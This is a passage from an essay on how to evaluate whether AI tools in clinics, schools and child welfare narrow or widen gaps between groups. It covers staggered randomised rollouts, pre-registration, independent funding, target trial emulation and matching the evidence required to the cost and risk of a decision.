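(T_A + b_A) − (T_D + b_D) = (T_A − T_D) + (b_A − b_D).

If a study misestimates an AI system's effect on two groups by the same amount, the errors cancel, and the study still gets the change in the gap between them right. This might happen if a clinic sent all its patients a reminder letter when it installed an AI test. But if the clinic also ran an outreach campaign in Black neighbourhoods, the errors would differ, and the study would credit the AI with narrowing a gap that the campaign had narrowed. Unequal errors could just as easily hide a real narrowing. Readers can't tell which has happened from the size of the estimate, so they can't correct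 for the error by cutting the estimate by a half or three-quarters.

### What waiting costs

The best-known case against delay comes from Gates (2026), *Paul E. Farmer Butaro Dialogues on Health Equity and Innovation*, a speech in Rwanda. Gates said that if AI takes its normal course, it will mainly benefit rich countries, because that is where the customers and data centres are. He called this "a great injustice" and said AI should, if anything, go first to the people who need it most. About 4.8 million children die before the age of five each year, and children in Africa are eight times as likely to die as children in countries like the United States.

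American hospitals can buy any of more than 1,300 authorised AI devices, though very few of these have been tested in a trial that measured patients' health. Telling Rwanda to wait for such a trial would therefore seem to be a double standard.

The cost of waiting depends on whether the tool works, which is what a trial would find out. At the pace of the first Kenyan study, a Penda clinic handles about 12,000 visits a year. If the tool prevents five treatment failures per 1,000 patients, which is the Kenyan trial's central estimate, keeping it from 500 clinics for a year would cost

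500 × 12,000 × 0.005 = 30,000 treatment failures.

If the tool has no effect, keeping it from them would cost nothing. The Kenyan trial can't distinguish between these possibilities.

A health ministry that puts staff and money into an untested AI tool may be taking them from something that already works, and poor countries are least able to absorb such mistakes. In the same speech, Gates credited vaccines against pneumococcus and rotavirus with part of the fall in child deaths since 2000. He also listed open questions about AI in African clinics, such as whether it works well enough in local languages.

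The objection that trials cause delay is strongest against a rule that nobody may use a system until a trial has finished. It is much weaker against running a trial during a rollout. A rollout to 1,000 clinics, for example, can't start everywhere on the same day, so some clinics have to wait anyway, and choosing them by lottery adds little or no delay.

### Models that change faster than trials report

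An AI product may change several times during a trial, and may no longer be on sale when the results are published. The Kenyan studies tested a tool built on GPT-4o, which OpenAI had released in 2024, and the trial's results came out in 2026, when newer models were available. HM Treasury warns that the effects of an AI system may change substantially as the technology does.

The argument that old results are out of date applies to every study design, though. The study behind the claim that Allegheny County's tool narrowed a racial gap was observational, and nearly all of its data come from versions of the tool that the county has since replaced.

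A trial of a whole service can stay relevant after the model is upgraded, because a better model may not fix problems with how people use the system. In Kenya, clinicians fully followed the advice in only about a fifth of the red alerts that experts reviewed, and pupils in Tennessee seldom sent Khanmigo a mathematical question.

For systems that keep changing, HM Treasury advises rapid evaluations of each change and full evaluations at regular intervals, with a record of which model was running. Developers are well placed to run the rapid evaluations because they can randomise who gets each update. For example, a company can give the new version to a random half of its clinics for two months and compare them with the clinics still on the old one. This measures the effect of the update, but measuring the effect of the whole product still requires a comparison group that doesn't use it.

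### Outcomes too rare for an ordinary trial

Some outcomes are so rare that a trial of ordinary size can't detect an effect on them. In Kenya, a trial would need about 140,000 patients to detect a 13% cut in treatment failure, and several times more to compare the effects on rich and poor patients. If policymakers required trials of final outcomes for every group, they would in practice approve nothing.

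Observational data can provide a large enough sample, but a larger sample reduces only the error due to chance. Suppose that clinics adopting a tool would have had a failure rate 0.3 percentage points lower than other clinics even without it. If the tool cuts a 2% failure rate by 13%, its true benefit is 0.26 points. Comparing adopting clinics with the others would then, on average, show more than twice the true benefit, however many patients the study included.

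NICE's framework offers a more promising approach for diagnostic tests. A company can link its own accuracy figures to earlier studies of what happens to patients after a diagnosis. If older trials have shown that treating an eye disease prevents blindness, a new trial only needs to show that more people with the disease reach treatment. Reaching treatment is much more common than going blind, so the new trial can use a far smaller sample.

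Each step in such a chain can fail, and may fail more often for disadvantaged people. Chen and Chen want screening programmes to report the steps as linked proportions, because a failure at one step can cancel a good result at the step before. The invented figures below follow 100 people with eye disease from each of two groups.

| People remaining after each step | Richer patients | Poorer patients | Gap in points |
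|---|---|---|---|
| Had their eyes photographed | 80 | 75 | 5 |
| Photographs were readable | 72 | 60 | 12 |
| Attended the eye clinic | 50 | 30 | 20 |
| Got treatment | 45 | 24 | 21 |

A programme that reported only the first row would seem to have almost closed the gap.

### Whether claims of harm get an easier ride

Many well-known claims that AI harms disadvantaged groups also rest on non-randomised evidence. The estimate that fixing a hospital algorithm would more than double the Black share of selected patients comes from a simulation, and so does the 20-point racial gap that Allegheny's scores would have produced on their own. Oregon gave up its child-welfare algorithm because of concerns about harm to Black families, without a trial showing such harm. A developer may fairly ask why simulations and observational records aren't enough to defend a system if they are enough to stop one.

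Claims about AI and inequity often differ in kind. Obermeyer and colleagues described an algorithm's output when they found that Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score. Anyone with the records can check that finding without a counterfactual. A claim that the algorithm widened the health gap between Black and white patients would need a counterfactual, and would deserve the same scrutiny as a claim that AI narrowed the gap.

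Families reported to a child protection agency bear the risk of being scored and can't opt out, so it seems reasonable that an agency should need better evidence to impose a risk score than to withdraw it. But if a tool does narrow a gap, withdrawing it on weak evidence hurts the people it was helping. Agencies don't always have to decide on weak evidence. Two Colorado counties ran trials that randomised which workers or families had a visible score.

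### Randomising who goes first

Most organisations introduce a system in stages, so they can randomise the order in which places receive it. HM Treasury recommends doing so where a gradual rollout is already planned. Places that start later are the comparison group until they receive the system, and nobody misses out permanently.

Suppose Horizon1000 picked at random 500 of its 1,000 clinics to start first. Suppose too that 2% of patients normally have a treatment failure and that clinics' underlying failure rates vary with a standard deviation of 1 point. If researchers followed n patients per clinic, the standard error of the difference between the two sets of clinics, in percentage points, would be

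√(2/500 × (1² + 196/n)),

where 196 is the variance of a single patient's outcome (0.02 × 0.98, converted to squared points). With 50 patients per clinic the standard error is 0.14 points, and the trial has about 90% power to detect a 23% cut in failures, the size of the Kenyan estimate. With 200 per clinic it has about 83% power to detect a 13% cut. So a programme that is going ahead anyway could answer a question that the Kenyan researchers couldn't afford to answer. Following 50,000 or 200,000 patients would still be a large job, and it would be practical only if clinics' own records or cheap phone calls were good enough.

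A staggered rollout measures effects only until the late group gets the tool, so it can't show what happens over five years. Staff in the clinics still waiting may borrow the tool or change their habits in advance. And if the first clinics are all in one country, the result may not hold in others.

Small offices can randomise too. In HM Treasury's example, 12 grant officers process their applications over 20 working days, and each day six officers chosen at random use the AI system. This gives 120 officer-days with the system and 120 without (the figure of 60 each in the guidance seems to be a mistake). However, officers who switch back and forth may work differently from those who use the system every day.

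When everyone already has access to an AI system, evaluators can randomise encouragement to use it, such as training or reminders. Suppose a reading tutor raises the pass rate of pupils who use it by 10 points, and encouragement raises the share who use it from 30% to 50%. The encouraged group's pass rate will be only 0.2 × 10 = 2 points higher. Because this difference is a fifth of the tutor's effect on its users, the trial needs about 25 times as many pupils as one in which one group used the tutor and the other did not. That makes it a poor choice for a small school district, though a company with a million users could run it in a term. The trial also measures the effect only on pupils who use the tutor because they were encouraged to.

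### Naming the gap before seeing the data

Huang and colleagues had 15 possible pairs of racial groups to compare at Johns Hopkins, and the pair they highlighted in their abstract was not the one most readers would expect. Publicly committing to a comparison in advance removes the freedom to choose which pair to highlight. The 2026 edition of the Magenta Book, the British government's main guidance on evaluation, recommends that evaluators register their protocols before they start, according to the UK Civil Service's *Major shift in government evaluation as Magenta Book is updated* (2026).

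A useful commitment is specific. For an AI eye test, it might compare Medicaid patients with privately insured patients on the share treated within six months of a positive result. The main measure might be the difference in percentage points, with the ratio reported alongside. The commitment would also include the smallest change in the gap that would count as success. Chen and Chen argue that equity should be a primary outcome of AI screening. If a trial followed this literally, it would usually need many more participants, because a trial has to be large enough for its primary outcome. Recruiting extra people from the smaller group would offset only part of the increase.

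Registration doesn't stop researchers from exploring the data afterwards. Unexpected differences between groups can be important, especially if they are harmful, so researchers should report them and label them as unplanned. A government shouldn't treat these differences as established until they appear in another study too.

### Paying for the evaluation

Independent funding matters because sponsors can influence a result through their choice of comparator, sites and outcome without breaking any rule. This concern also applies to cost-effectiveness studies of AI. NICE created a reporting standard for them after a review found problems including conflicts of interest and a lack of transparency, according to HTN's *NICE launches reporting standards and tool for evaluations of AI technologies*. Better reporting helps readers spot a conflict, but a sponsor may still have chosen the comparator.

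A funder could set aside part of each programme's budget for an evaluator that the developer doesn't choose. A publicly funded British trial costs about £1.3 million on average, which is 3% to 4% of Horizon1000's $50 million. RAND's federally funded trial of Zearn is a workable model.

Foundations and governments aren't neutral either. The Gates Foundation wants AI to succeed in African clinics, and a minister who has announced a programme wants it to work. Still, the foundation's trial in Kenya reported a main result that was not statistically significant, which is some evidence that a committed funder can pay for an honest test. Registration also helps, because a funder that has publicly named the outcome will find it harder to hide the result.

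### Emulating a trial in existing records

When a system is already in use everywhere and randomisation is impossible, researchers can write the protocol for the trial they would have liked to run and follow it as closely as existing records allow. The epidemiologists Miguel Hernán and James Robins set out this approach, called target trial emulation, in 2016. The protocol specifies who is eligible, which courses of action it compares, when follow-up starts and how long it lasts.

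Designing an analysis to emulate a trial prevents some errors that are easy to make with usage data. Zearn's comparisons defined heavy users by the lessons they completed over a whole year. A real trial could not group pupils that way, because nobody knows in September who will finish the lessons. Pupils who fall ill or get stuck complete fewer of them, so the light-use group ends up with more pupils who were having a bad year. An emulated trial would start with every pupil in September, compare schools that had timetabled three lessons a week with schools that had not, and keep counting pupils who later stopped doing the lessons.

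Emulation can't adjust for differences that the records don't contain. For example, schools that schedule time for the software may also have better maths teachers. HM Treasury therefore suggests designing the rollout to make later comparison easier, for instance by using a fixed cutoff to decide who gets the system. People just above and just below the cutoff should be similar, so researchers can compare them. Allegheny County's high-risk warning, which appears only above a score of 17, creates such a cutoff.

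### Matching the evidence to the cost and the risk

Most official standards already call for more evidence when the stakes are higher. NICE sorts products into tiers by their potential risk to patients and the health system, and OMB reserves its stricter rules for high-impact AI. The Magenta Book gives priority to evaluating policies that are prominent, uncertain or likely to provide lessons, and HM Treasury thinks many AI projects meet these criteria.

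The evidence required for a claim should depend on what people intend to do with it, as well as on the risk to the tool's users. A scheduling tool, for example, may be harmless to patients and still do damage if a hospital cites it as the reason to close an outreach clinic.

| Decision | Proportionate evidence |
|---|---|
| A clinic tries a cheap tool that it can switch off | Accuracy and usage, broken down by group |
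| A school district renews a licence because the tool helps poor pupils | A fair comparison of poor pupils with and without the tool |
| A county makes a risk score the default in decisions about families | A randomised rollout before the rule becomes permanent |
| A government cuts another service because AI has narrowed a gap | Effects on both groups, compared with the service it would cut |

Evaluators can also save money by choosing which questions to ask first. HM Treasury's *Test and Learn*, a new annex to the Magenta Book, advises starting with the most uncertain or risky assumptions. For an AI tool in a Rwandan clinic, these might be that the connection holds, that the tool copes with Kinyarwanda and that nurses act on its advice. A few weeks of testing in ten clinics could show whether any of these is false. If one is, there would be no reason to pay for a large trial of that version.

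Whether a trial is worth its cost depends on who pays for it. It is unreasonable to expect one clinic to follow 140,000 patients before trying a tool as cheap as AI Consult. But for a funder planning to spend $1 billion on AI, a $2 million trial is 0.2% of the budget, and it pays for itself if it makes the rest of the spending more than 0.2% more effective.
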